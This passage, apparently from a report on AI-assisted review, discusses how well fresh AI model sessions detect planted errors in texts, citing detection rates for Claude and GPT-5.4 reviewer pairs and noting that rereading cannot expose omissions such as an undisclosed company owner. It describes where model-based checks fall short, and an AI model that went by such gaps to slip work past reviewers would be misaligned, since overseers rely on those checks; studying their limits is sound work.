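Fresh reviewers also miss many errors that nobody tried to hide. In the test of fresh sessions, they found an average of 27% of the planted errors. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), a follow-up using the same texts, found that two fresh reviews by Claude together caught 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 caught 56.7%. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the improvement may have come from a stronger reviewer rather than from combining different models. An automatic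 matcher identified which errors the reviews had found, and nobody checked its accuracy by hand.

A second model might detect an inconsistency in the backup report that the first one missed. But if the report is consistent and omits who owns the testing company, rereading it won't reveal the problem. The buyer would have to look up the owner in a company register.
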